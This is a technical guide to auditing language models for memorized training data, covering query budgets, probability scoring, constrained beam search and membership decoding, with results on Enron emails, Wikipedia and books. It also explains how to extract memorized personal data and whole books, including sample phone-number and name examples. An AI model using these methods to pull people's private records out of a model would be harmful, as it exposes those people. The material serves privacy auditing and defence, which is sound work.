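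Cost can guide the number of queries in the deliberate search. Maricato estimates that 32 samples of 64 tokens cost about two cents at $10 per million output tokens, so auditing 1,000 documents costs about $20. A budget of 32 queries per document is a reasonable screen for a large collection, but a stalker or fraudster targeting one person could afford thousands of times as many, since $100 buys roughly 156,000 queries at the same price. Someone who has downloaded the model's weights is limited only by computing time.

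For accidental exposure, the auditor needs two numbers. The first, *N*, is the number of queries, from all users over the period in question, that could make the model output a particular record. The second, *r*, is the highest acceptable chance that at least one of them does. The more harm a single leak would do, the smaller *r* should be. An *r* of 50% might be acceptable for an office phone number that a company publishes on its website, but *r* should be far lower for a diagnosis or the address of someone hiding from a violent partner.

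The highest acceptable extraction probability *p* is the one at which all *N* queries miss with a probability of 1 − *r*, so (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> = 1 − *r*. To rule out that *p* with 95% confidence, the auditor needs *n* misses in a row, where (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both equations and dividing one by the other removes *p*:

$$n = N \times \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-r)}$$

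If a service has 200,000 users, and one in a hundred sends one query a year that could make the model output the record, then *N* is 2,000.

| Acceptable chance of a leak in a year | Highest acceptable extraction probability | Queries without a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00035 | 8,600 |
| 10% | 0.00005 | 57,000 |
| 1% | 0.000005 | 600,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0000005 | 6 million |

The auditor has to make more queries than all the users together, about four times as many to limit the chance of extraction to 50% and about 300 times as many to limit it to 1%. At Maricato's price, 600,000 queries cost about $380, which is affordable for one record but comes to $3.8 million for 10,000. An auditor with strict limits and many records therefore needs to calculate the probabilities instead. Overestimating *N* is safer, since nobody knows exactly how often users will write something close to a given prefix.

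An auditor needs fewer queries to bound the average extraction probability across records than to bound the probability for each record. If three million queries, spread evenly over 10,000 records, produce no hits, the auditor can be 95% confident that the average is below one in a million. But each record received only 300 queries, and a record with an extraction probability of 0.003 would produce no hits in 300 queries 41% of the time. The average may be enough for a developer who wants to estimate the total number of leaks, but it isn't enough to promise each person in the data that their own risk is that low.

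A small first round of queries can help an auditor decide how much more testing is worthwhile. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports results from ten generations for each of about 1,000 training prefixes. With the Comma model, 2.15% of single generations reproduced the next 50 tokens, and 3.1% of prefixes led to at least one such match in ten tries. With another model, DFM, tested on one of its training collections, the figures were 1.04% and 2.5%. The nine extra tries therefore raised the rate by less than half for Comma but more than doubled it for DFM. An auditor who sees a rise like DFM's should expect further queries to find more, and should extend the test, at least for the most harmful records. The auditor should also include the rule for extending the test in the written claim.

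A test whose results level off after a few queries may still miss records that leak. In Maricato's comparison of training and held-out documents, one sample with a 64-token prefix produced a gap 90% as large as 32 samples did. That gap is an average over documents, so one sample may not find 90% of the records that leak.

### What model reports disclose

Few of the recent model reports below state the decoding method in the section that gives the memorization result.

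| Report | Texts tested | Decoding method stated with the test |
|---|---|---|
| *Gemma 2* (2024) | Uniform sample of the training data | None |
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | Large sample, size not given | None |
| *Gemini 2.5* (2025) | Over 700,000 documents | None |
| *VaultGemma* (2025) | About one million samples | None |
| *Apertus* (2025) | Books seen up to 128 times in training | Greedy decoding and top-p sampling |
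| *Memory Decoder at Scale* | Examples from the training data | Greedy decoding |

The first four reports come from Google and describe nearly the same test, with the usual 50-token prefix and suffix, and separate counts for exact matches and for matches within an edit distance of 10%. For the method, the VaultGemma report refers to the Gemma 3 report, which refers to the Gemma 2 report, which refers to the original Gemma report. These sections don't state the decoding method, though it was probably greedy decoding, which is the standard. The evaluation and safety sections of the July 2026 Gemma 4 report describe how Google filtered personal information out of the training data, but give no memorization rate.

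The omission changes what a result means. Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy and detected no memorization in about a million samples. If it used greedy decoding, then with 95% confidence fewer than about three in a million such texts are extractable that way. This sets no direct limit on texts that greedy decoding misses and sampling finds, such as the Pythia 12B passage that appeared once in six queries. If Google instead drew one random sample per text at temperature 1, the average extraction probability is below three in a million, and no more than about 30 texts in a million could have a probability of 0.1 or higher. The second reading is much stronger evidence about users who sample. (Differential privacy limits what the model can reveal independently of this test.)

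Google also searched for personal information in the outputs it counted as memorized, and found none for Gemma 3 or the Gemini 2 models. The search covered only outputs that passed the match test. If the decoding method changed one digit of a phone number at an early token and the rest of the output then diverged from the training text, Google would not have searched that output.

The developers of Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, give a good reason to test more than one decoding method. With greedy decoding, their 70-billion-parameter model often repeated itself over the 500 tokens of the test. Repetitive output can't match a book, so the model might have passed a greedy test because of the repetition, even if it had memorized text. The developers repeated the test with top-p sampling, again found no verbatim memorization, and concluded that their training method had worked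 under both decoding methods.

### The European standard for anonymity

In the European Union, whether data protection law applies to a model depends partly on whether personal data can be extracted from it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, held in Opinion 28/2024 (adopted in December 2024) that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case.

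For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both conditions apply to every person in the data and take account of all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. If a model meets them and its operation involves no other personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to that operation.

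The opinion does not prescribe a decoding method or a number of queries, or give a figure for "insignificant". But its wording rules out relying on an average memorization rate, which can't establish that the likelihood is insignificant for each person, or on a result at the default settings if people can readily change them. Unintentional disclosure also counts, so the number of ordinary users matters as well as an attacker's skill. The Board expects the depth of testing to reflect whether a model is open to an unknown number of people or only to a company's employees.

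The Board lists the reproduction of training data among the attacks that developers should test for, but adds that passing such tests is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. A developer who has run greedy decoding once per text has therefore shown little about whether the model would resist someone who samples a thousand times. The authorities can ask for the documentation that would reveal this limitation.

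The law on what counts as personal data has since changed. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with names replaced by codes are not always personal data for everyone. It can depend on whether the party holding the data has reasonable means of identifying the people. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR, and an auditor should check the status of that proposal before relying on it. The ruling did not concern language models, but its reasoning might help a company that can reach a model only through a filtered interface. It would be of little help to a developer who holds the weights and can run any decoding method on them.

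## Calculating the probability that a known text comes out

Sampling takes about 600,000 queries to rule out an extraction probability above 0.000005 for a single record. An auditor who has the record and can read the model's token probabilities can instead calculate the extraction probability from one run of the model, without generating any text.

### One pass over the text

Generating 50 tokens takes 50 runs of the model, but an auditor who already has the training text can feed in the prefix and suffix together and get predictions for every position in one run, as happens during training. The auditor then reads off the probability of each token that comes next in the text. Researchers call this teacher forcing because the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have generated different ones.

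Those are the right conditions for the calculation, since the model can only produce the exact suffix if it has got every earlier token right. The extraction probability, written *p*<sub>*z*</sub> here, is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*m*</sub>:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(s_t \mid \text{prefix}, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})$$

Each *P* is the token's probability after the decoding method has adjusted it. Programs usually add the logarithms of these probabilities and convert the total back to a probability, because multiplying many small numbers loses accuracy.

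Hayes and colleagues, who introduced this way of measuring extraction, fed each text into the model one token at a time. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a single pass gives the same probabilities and takes less time than generating one greedy continuation. On a machine with four graphics processors, they scored 10,000 texts of 100 tokens with Pythia 1B in about two and a half minutes.

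When Hayes and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from Pythia 6.9B for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, the passages appeared about as often as the calculation predicted.

The result depends on the exact input. When Cooper and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments, they found that the original code had left out a special token marking the start of a text. Adding it raised the highest extraction rate for Pythia 1B from 5.27% to 5.52% and lowered the greedy rate from 0.76% to 0.74%. The changes are small, but an auditor should still build the input the way the deployed system does.

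### From token probabilities to queries

The extraction probability *p*<sub>*z*</sub> also determines whether a text is (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable, as Hayes and colleagues define it. A text qualifies if the chance of at least one exact match in *n* independent queries, 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>*z*</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>, is at least *p*. The standard greedy test is the special case in which *n* and *p* are both 1. Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no values for *n* and *p*, because a risk that is tolerable for a stock phrase may not be tolerable for personal data.

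Suppose a training text reads "The extension for the records office is 4719", and each digit is one token. The model gives the four digits probabilities of 0.20, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.95. Their product is 0.0855, so the model outputs the full number about once in 12 queries. It takes 8 queries to have a 50% chance of seeing the number at least once, and 34 to have a 95% chance. In the notation of Hayes and colleagues, the text is (8, 0.5)- and (34, 0.95)-discoverably extractable.

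The first digit is the hardest to predict in this example, as is common with short identifiers. Tiwari and Suh found that in four-token names, the last token was on average 5 to 10 times as probable as the first. In 50-token suffixes, the difference was only about 10%.

### Rescoring the same output

Temperature, top-k and top-p only change the model's probabilities after it has run. An auditor who stores the probability of every possible next token at each position in the text can therefore calculate the text's probability under any of these settings without running the model again. For a temperature *T*, the auditor raises each stored probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the probabilities at each position to sum to 1.

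In the extension example, suppose the candidates for the first digit are "2", "3", "4" and "5", with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. For the second digit, "7" has probability 0.50 and its two alternatives have 0.30 and 0.20. The last two digits have one alternative each.

| Decoding method | "4" | "7" | "1" | "9" | Whole number | Queries for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.086 | 34 |
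| Temperature 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.086 | 34 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 31 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | Never |
| Top-p, p = 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 | 0.139 | 21 |

Halving the temperature makes the first digit less likely and the others more likely, and here the changes happen to cancel out. With *k* = 2, the correct first digit ranks third, so it is excluded and the whole product is zero.

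Storing the full output takes a lot of space. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and two bytes per score, a 50-token suffix needs 3.2 megabytes, so 10,000 texts need 32 gigabytes. An auditor who has already chosen the settings can calculate the results during the run and keep only those. Storing only the correct token's probability is not enough, because it doesn't show the token's rank or how the remaining probability was divided among the other tokens. If a system combines settings, the calculation has to apply them in the same order as the system does. Temperature changes which tokens a top-p cut-off keeps, so reversing the two steps can give a different result.

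Hayes and colleagues explain that an auditor who stores the value for every position can also move the boundary between prefix and suffix, or shorten the suffix, by adding up a different set of logarithms. A prefix that begins later in the text needs a new run, because each prediction depends on all the input before it.

### The Enron emails

Hayes and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile, using 50-token prefixes and suffixes. They used top-k sampling with *k* = 40 and temperature 1. The highest rate in the table is the share of emails that the model would eventually generate with unlimited queries.

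| Model | Greedy rate | Highest rate with top-k sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.76% | 5.27% | 6.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% | 7.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% | 5.2 |

The gap between the extraction rate under greedy decoding and the rate with repeated queries grows from 7.74 percentage points for Pythia 2.8B to 13 for Pythia 12B. Hayes and colleagues conclude that greedy decoding underestimates extraction more severely in larger models, but the ratio between the two rates is smallest for the largest model. They also found that for phone numbers repeated in the Pile, the gap widened the more often a number appeared.

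The highest rates include every email that top-k sampling does not rule out, even those so improbable that nobody would ever see them. They also depend on *k*. Plain sampling rules nothing out, so its highest rate would be 100% for any model. A rate for a stated number of queries is more informative. With Pythia 2.8B, 4.4% of the emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 queries. That is a little over three times the greedy rate, rather than seven times, but an audit that used only greedy decoding would still miss a large amount of text.

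Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. It extracted more of the emails from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size that was also trained on the Pile. With top-k sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate at every number of queries, given the same required probability of extraction. A developer who used the standard greedy test to choose the model that leaks less would have picked GPT-Neo, which leaks more under top-k sampling. However, a greedy extraction rate of 0.76% is just 76 of the 10,000 emails, so chance may have contributed to the reversal.

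The greedy test overstates the risk of extraction by sampling when there are few queries and the required chance of success is high. For Pythia 2.8B, the top-k extraction rate overtook the greedy rate after about 3 queries when the required chance was 10%, about 17 when it was 50%, and about 169 when it was 99.9%. With fewer queries, the greedy test reported more extraction than top-k sampling would produce.

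All three crossing points follow from the fact that about 1.3% of the emails had an extraction probability of 0.04 or more. By the formula, a text with a probability of 0.04 has a 12% chance of appearing within 3 queries, a 50% chance within 17 and a 99.9% chance within 169. A text would need an extraction probability of about one half to appear within ten queries with 99.9% certainty, and few of the emails come near that. Hayes and colleagues therefore suggest that the greedy rates in model reports may give too pessimistic a picture of what end users encounter.

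This point is fair for a single user who makes a few queries. It is less reassuring about privacy, where a 10% chance of exposing someone's details is already serious. Limiting queries per account also does little if thousands of accounts can send similar prompts.

With enough queries, a model might produce a text by luck, without having memorized it. To see how often this happens, Hayes and colleagues scored 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam-filter test collection, which they treated as unseen by the model. With Pythia 2.8B, 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 queries, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. When they lowered the threshold to 10%, the share of unseen emails that met it stayed below 1% even with very large numbers of queries, while the share of Enron emails was above 5%.

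The difference makes luck a poor explanation for most of the Enron results. If the two collections were equally predictable, about one in 15 of the Enron emails counted at the 90% level would be counted for reasons other than memorization. This is a rough estimate, because a spam-filter collection and one company's correspondence differ in more than whether the model trained on them. Matched controls would give a better one.

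### Individual texts behind the average

Tiwari and Suh showed how far a one-query extraction rate can understate leakage. Because they had a probability for every text, they could also track how each text's probability changed as they varied the model and the prompt.

Larger models and longer prefixes extract more text on average, but many texts do not follow this pattern. Tiwari and Suh scored the same texts with five sizes of OPT, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Between 27% and 40% of the texts, depending on the set, were easier to extract from one of the middle sizes than from the largest. They also varied the prefix from 10 to 50 tokens, and about a third of the 50-token suffixes were most likely to come out with a prefix of intermediate length. One news report continued "Foreign Minister" with the name Heiko Maas, and the smallest model was the most likely to complete it,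 with a probability of 0.46.

These percentages count any peak in the middle, however slight, and include texts that nobody could realistically extract. For one example, a piece of program code, the highest probability under any of the models was about one in 85 million. A model can also complete a politician's name from general knowledge. Still, an auditor who tests only the largest model in a family with the longest prefix can't assume that every person's result is a worst case. Scoring takes little enough compute to repeat for each available model and for several prefix lengths.

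### Two hundred books

Cooper and colleagues used the same calculation to search entire books. They scored 200 books with 14 downloadable models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books used to train the Pythia and Llama models. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, used the first 50 tokens as the prefix, and calculated the probability of the other 50 under top-k sampling with *k* = 40. This produced about 27,000 overlapping passages from *The Great Gatsby*.

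They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.001, or once in 1,000 queries. A 50-token suffix reaches that level only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least about 87%. They then measured coverage, the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one extracted suffix.

| Book | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
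|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.41% | 2.62% | 34.83% | 58.21% | 96.27% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 1.88% | 16.21% | 67.27% | 30.59% | 81.19% |
| *Ulysses* | 0.10% | 0.61% | 1.55% | 0.88% | 76.11% |
| *The Alchemist* | 0.66% | 2.92% | 11.90% | 5.84% | 49.06% |
| *Beloved* | 0.09% | 0.45% | 1.87% | 1.55% | 12.54% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.36% | 0.29% | 0.32% | 0.38% | 0.43% |

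Most of the 200 books had results similar to those for *Sandman Slim*, whose author was among those suing Meta. On randomly chosen passages from Books3, even Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of only about 0.6%, though nearly all of one novel can be extracted in pieces. Model size alone does not explain the differences. Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B are close in size and were both trained on Books3, yet their coverage of *Ulysses* is 1.55% and 76.11%, respectively.

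Coverage is a generous measure because the windows overlap. A typical character appears in 15 or more suffixes and counts as covered if any one of them succeeds. Coverage also falls as the threshold rises. For *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B, it is 96% at a threshold of 0.001, 91% at 0.01, 75% at 0.1 and 43% at 0.5.

High coverage also doesn't mean that someone could obtain a book in one piece, since the test supplies a fresh 50 tokens of the real text every time. To test this for *Harry Potter*, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and generated 50 tokens at a time with a beam search that kept eight partial texts. After that, they gave the model only its own output, plus a new chapter heading whenever it would have ended the text. This produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

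To check the threshold, they scored four books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting data for Llama 3.1. In one of them, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, Llama 3.1 70B gave every passage a probability below 10<sup>-15</sup>, except the copyright notice and popular quotations. A threshold of 0.001 is therefore a very cautious test for memorization. The same group's later work calibrates thresholds on text the model never saw.

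The safety limit on extraction probability for personal data should depend on how many queries someone could make. A limit of 0.001 would be a mistake, because a phone number with a probability of 0.0005 per query would fall under it, yet someone who made 6,000 queries would have a 95% chance of getting the number.

### What the calculation leaves out

The method needs the probability of every token in the suffix, which rules out most chat products and some developer interfaces.

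The auditor must know the target text in advance. A developer with the training data can look it up, but outsiders often have to guess what the data contained. Hayes and colleagues did not have the training sets of Llama and OPT, so they scored web pages that might have been in them and expected their estimates to be too low. The calculation also can't uncover a memorized text that nobody thought to score. The first attack on GPT-2 found such texts by letting the model generate freely.

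Each result applies to one prompt. Cooper and colleagues found coverage of about 12.5% for *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, they also stress that a low score is not evidence that the text was absent from the training data, because models do not memorize everything they train on.

The product of the token probabilities is the probability of one exact sequence. If a model reliably reproduces a medical note with one comma missing, the original note's calculated probability can be close to zero. Scoring the variants separately soon becomes impractical, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing one token in a 50-token suffix can produce about 1.6 million different sequences.

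## Searching for near matches and for text that sampling rarely produces

The one-pass calculation misses near copies and measures only how often random sampling would produce a text. Someone who can read a model's token probabilities can search directly for the most probable continuations instead of waiting for a text to turn up by chance.

### Why a search can succeed where sampling fails

The probabilities of all continuations of a prefix add up to 1, so at most 1/*p* of them can have a probability of *p* or more. If someone could list the continuations from most to least probable, one with probability *p* would appear within the first 1/*p* entries. A continuation with a probability of 0.001 would therefore take at most 1,000 guesses to find, while sampling needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of producing it.

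The text often appears much sooner. One example is the suffix used earlier to show the effect of a low temperature, which plain sampling produces only about once in 86 million queries. Of its tokens, 49 have a probability of 0.7 against 0.3 for the alternative, and one has 0.45 against 0.55. If the probabilities at each position don't depend on the earlier tokens, the most probable continuation has the more probable token at every position, and replacing the 0.55 token with the 0.45 one lowers the probability less than any other change. The suffix is therefore the second most probable continuation, and an ideal searcher would find it in two guesses. Sampling is slow here because it usually draws one of a vast number of less likely continuations, which together hold nearly all the probability. An ordered search reaches the target before any of them.

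A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10<sup>225</sup> possible 50-token continuations, too many to list. Beam search approximates the most probable ones by discarding most partial texts along the way. Carlini and colleagues found little gain from beam search in 2022, but they compared only one output per prompt. Someone looking for a phone number could try every number in the list that beam search returns.

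A query budget should therefore allow for searching as well as sampling. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues count a memorized text as extractable if sampling, or another decoding procedure that uses a similar amount of compute, produces it within the budget. The search needs the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, so anyone who has the model's weights can run it, as can customers of interfaces that return those probabilities.

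### Adding up the near matches

To count near matches, an auditor needs a measure of distance between two texts. The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which the tokens differ. It handles shifted text badly, because a copy that drops the first token and gains one at the end may differ at every position. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, so the same copy is only two edits away.

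The near-verbatim extraction probability is the total probability of all the texts within a chosen distance of the target:

$$p_{z,\varepsilon} = \sum_{v\,:\,d(v,s)\le\varepsilon} P(v \mid \text{prefix})$$

Here *s* is the target suffix, *d* is the distance and *ε* is the largest distance allowed. With *ε* = 0, only the target qualifies, and the formula gives the ordinary extraction probability.

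The sum has too many terms to compute. Allowing a second substitution in a 50-token suffix raises the number of texts from about 1.6 million to about 1.25 trillion, because there are 1,225 pairs of positions and 31,999<sup>2</sup> ways to fill each pair. At the speed Cooper and colleagues reached with Pythia 1B, scoring them all would take about 600 years for a single target. Nearly all of these texts have negligible probability, such as one with "jazz" in place of "the".

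Sampling avoids the useless candidates but needs many samples. With *M* samples, the standard error of an estimated probability *p* is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*M*. To reduce this error to a tenth of *p*, the auditor needs about 100/*p* samples, or 100,000 for a probability of 0.001. Cooper and colleagues give the same figure for a reliable estimate. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby* under Llama 2 7B, they found that 30 samples were compatible with any probability from zero to more than 10%.

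### How the constrained search works

Cooper and colleagues' alternative is decoding-constrained beam search, a beam search that uses the probabilities of a stated decoding method. Their main version uses top-k sampling with *k* = 40 and keeps 20 partial texts. For a 50-token suffix it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prefix, rescale the probabilities of the 40 leading tokens so that they add up to 1, and keep the 20 most probable.
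2. Run the model on each of the 20 partial texts and extend each by its own 40 leading tokens, again with rescaled probabilities. This gives 800 candidates. The probability of each is the product of its tokens' probabilities so far.
3. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and repeat step 2 until they are 50 tokens long. After the last extension, keep all 800.
4. Compare each of the 800 with the target, discard those beyond the allowed distance, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

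A smaller example shows what the total means. Suppose the target is "Tuesday at noon", each word is one token, *k* is 2, the search keeps two partial texts, and one substitution is allowed. The first token is "Tuesday" with a probability of 0.6 or "Monday" with 0.4. After "Tuesday", the next token is "at" with 0.9 or "around" with 0.1. After "Monday", those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The search keeps "Tuesday at" (0.54) and "Monday at" (0.32) and drops the two with "around". After "Tuesday at", the last token is "noon" with 0.7 or "nine" with 0.3. After "Monday at", the two are equally likely.

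| Continuation | Probability | Tokens changed | Near match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday at noon | 0.378 | 0 | Yes |
| Tuesday at nine | 0.162 | 1 | Yes |
| Monday at noon | 0.160 | 1 | Yes |
| Monday at nine | 0.160 | 2 | No |
| Anything starting "Tuesday around" | 0.060 | 1 or more | Dropped |
| Anything starting "Monday around" | 0.080 | 2 or more | Dropped |

The near matches add up to 0.70. This is a lower bound on the near-verbatim extraction probability, because each text in the sum is a near match and is counted once, at its exact probability under the decoding method. The search may have missed others, such as "Tuesday around noon", but they could only raise the total. Texts starting with "Monday around" already have two changes, so any missed near matches must come from the 0.06 for "Tuesday around", and the true value cannot exceed 0.76.

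The argument that limits a text's rank also shows that a search that keeps the 20 most probable partial texts at each step always finds any complete text with a probability above 1/21, or 4.8%. Adding tokens never raises a text's probability, so such a text was above 1/21 at every earlier step too. The search would drop it only if 20 other partial texts were at least as probable, but the 21 probabilities would then add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

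Below 4.8%, memorized text is not guaranteed to survive, but it has a good chance. If a 50-token suffix has a probability of 0.001, at most nine of its tokens can have a probability of one half or less, since ten would bring the product below 0.001. The other 41 or more each have a probability above one half, so each is the most likely token at its position.

The search can miss a text whose least predictable token comes early, as often happens with names and identifiers. Suppose the first token of an account number ranks 25th, with a probability of 0.02, and the model gives each later token a probability of 1. Sampling would produce the number about once in 50 queries. The search would drop it at the first step, before the later tokens could raise its ranking. An auditor testing identifiers should therefore keep more partial texts or run sampling as well.

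The search is cheap compared with sampling. Cooper and colleagues compare costs by the number of tokens a model has to process for one text, with a prefix and suffix of 50 tokens each:

| Method | Tokens processed | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99 | One continuation |
| One-pass calculation | 100 | Exact probability of one known text |
| Search with 20 partial texts | 1,030 | Up to 800 continuations and their exact probabilities |
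| 20 samples | 1,030 | 20 random continuations |
| 3,000 samples | 147,050 | 95% chance of seeing a near match if their total probability is 0.001 |
| 100,000 samples | 4,900,050 | An estimate of that probability with a standard error of 10% |

One search uses as much compute as drawing 20 samples, which have only an 18% chance of including a near match when the near-verbatim probability is 0.01. For the *Gatsby* passage on which 30 samples were inconclusive, the search gave a lower bound of about 0.01 on that probability, or 89.4% of the estimate from 10,000 samples.

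A second version discards partial texts as soon as they can no longer finish within the allowed distance, which leaves room for others. With the Hamming distance, it only has to count mismatches, because later tokens can't undo them. With the Levenshtein distance, a later insertion can realign the text with the target, so the program compares the partial text with several starting portions of the target, each a different length, and discards it only when all of them are too far away. This version usually gives a higher bound and can stop early when no partial texts are left, although Cooper and colleagues construct a case in which it does worse.

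The basic search uses the target only at the end, so someone who doesn't know the secret could run it and get the same 800 candidates. The second version needs the target at every step, so only someone who already has the text can run it. Auditors can use it for measurement, but it doesn't simulate an attack.

### What near matches add

For the *Gatsby* passage that greedy decoding narrowly missed on Llama 1 13B, the exact text has a probability of 0.143, the greedy near-copy 0.148 and a third variant 0.067, for a total of 0.358. The near matches among all 800 candidates have a total probability of 0.716, so the model generates text within five edits of the passage in at least seven out of ten queries on average.

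Cooper and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with published training data, on 10,000 Wikipedia articles from that data. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.001, except under greedy decoding.

| Test | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Search with 20 partial texts | 1.42% | 2.57% |
| One-pass calculation | 1.61% | Not possible |

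Accepting near matches raises the extraction rate by about 60%, from 1.61% of passages to 2.57%. The 1.61% is the rate of exact matches found by the one-pass calculation. The search found exact matches in only 1.42% of passages, missing 19 of the 161, and starting from that figure would put the increase at about 80%. The search may have missed near matches too, so even 60% may be too low.

Greedy decoding flags 1.62% of passages when outputs within five edits count as matches, almost the same share as the exact one-pass calculation. An auditor who can't read probabilities can therefore recover some of the missing cases by accepting near matches, though the two tests may not flag the same passages.

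The largest changes came from Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*. Of 13,390 overlapping passages, 1,606 fell below the threshold on exact matching but reached it once near matches counted. Exact matching gave 1,289 of them a probability of zero because at least one token of the original was outside the model's top 40. The near-verbatim probability of the 1,606 passages averaged 0.086, and the highest was 0.863. In one passage, the model added a space after a dash where the original had none. Texts one edit away from that passage had a probability of 0.777, so the model reproduced it almost verbatim in most queries, but an exact-match test did not detect this.

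Cooper and colleagues suggest that such variants may come from training on several editions of a book. How much near matches matter depends on the text and the model. The exact wording made up only 0.03% of the near-verbatim probability in the median extractable Wikipedia passage under OLMo 2 7B, compared with 27.5% in the median extractable *Gatsby* passage under Llama 2 7B. On Enron emails, counting near matches raised Pythia 12B's extraction rate from 6.52% with the one-pass calculation to at least 7.80%, a much smaller relative gain than on Wikipedia.

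Five edits in 50 tokens are harmless in a novel but can change every digit of a short phone number. In the example above, "Tuesday at nine" counts as a near match even though it gives the wrong appointment time. An auditor testing personal data should require the sensitive tokens to be correct and allow edits only elsewhere. The basic search returns the candidates themselves, so the auditor can apply any rule to them without running the model again. If the time must be correct, only the two texts with "noon" count, and the lower bound falls from 0.70 to 0.54.

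### Using a second model as a guide

Beam search looks for text to which a model assigns high probability, whether that text is memorized or merely fluent. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri try to distinguish the two during generation. Their method, membership decoding, compares the model under test with a reference model that has probably memorized less. If the tested model assigns a token a much higher probability than the reference model does, the token is more likely to come from the training text.

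At each step, the method takes the tested model's 20 most probable tokens, gives each a score, and appends the one with the highest score. If *P* is a token's probability under the tested model and *R* its probability under the reference model, the score at Chen and Shokri's usual setting is

$$\text{score} = \frac{2P}{1.5R + 0.5}$$

Suppose the text so far is "Please send the samples to Dr", and the tested model gives "Smith" a probability of 0.40 and "Novak" 0.35. Greedy decoding picks "Smith". The reference model gives "Smith" 0.30, because it is a common name, and "Novak" only 0.001. The scores are 0.84 for "Smith" and 1.40 for "Novak", so membership decoding picks "Novak".

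The constant 0.5 in the denominator keeps the method from picking very improbable tokens. Without it, the score would depend only on the ratio *P*/*R*, and a token with *P* = 0.0001 and *R* = 0.0000001 would outscore nearly every other token. Chen and Shokri tried the plain ratio, and it recovered almost no text, not even text that greedy decoding reproduces. With the constant, the denominator stays between 0.5 and 2, so a token can outscore the most probable token only if it has more than a quarter of that token's probability.

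Chen and Shokri measure how far a text is from greedy extraction by counting its greedy errors. At each position in the suffix, they feed in the correct text up to that point and check whether the model's most probable next token is the correct one. Because the earlier tokens are always correct, one mistake doesn't cause further ones. If a text has no errors, greedy decoding reproduces it. The Pythia 12B passage where greedy decoding went wrong at the 37th token has one error.

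The main experiment used 1,000 training sequences from each of seven kinds of text in the Pile. The suffix was the last ten tokens of each sequence, and the prefix had more than 100. The experiment tested five sizes of Pythia, with the 70-million-parameter version as the reference. The table gives the share of suffixes that membership decoding recovered in full, averaged over the seven kinds.

| Greedy errors in the suffix | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
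|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Greedy decoding would, by definition, score 100% in the first row and zero in the others. Membership decoding recovers some texts that greedy decoding cannot, but it fails on about one in seven that greedy decoding gets right. On code from GitHub, where Pythia 6.9B did best, greedy decoding reproduced 44.2% of the suffixes, and Chen and Shokri's figures imply that membership decoding reproduced about 43.7%. Together, the two would reach about 46.3%, so an auditor should run both.

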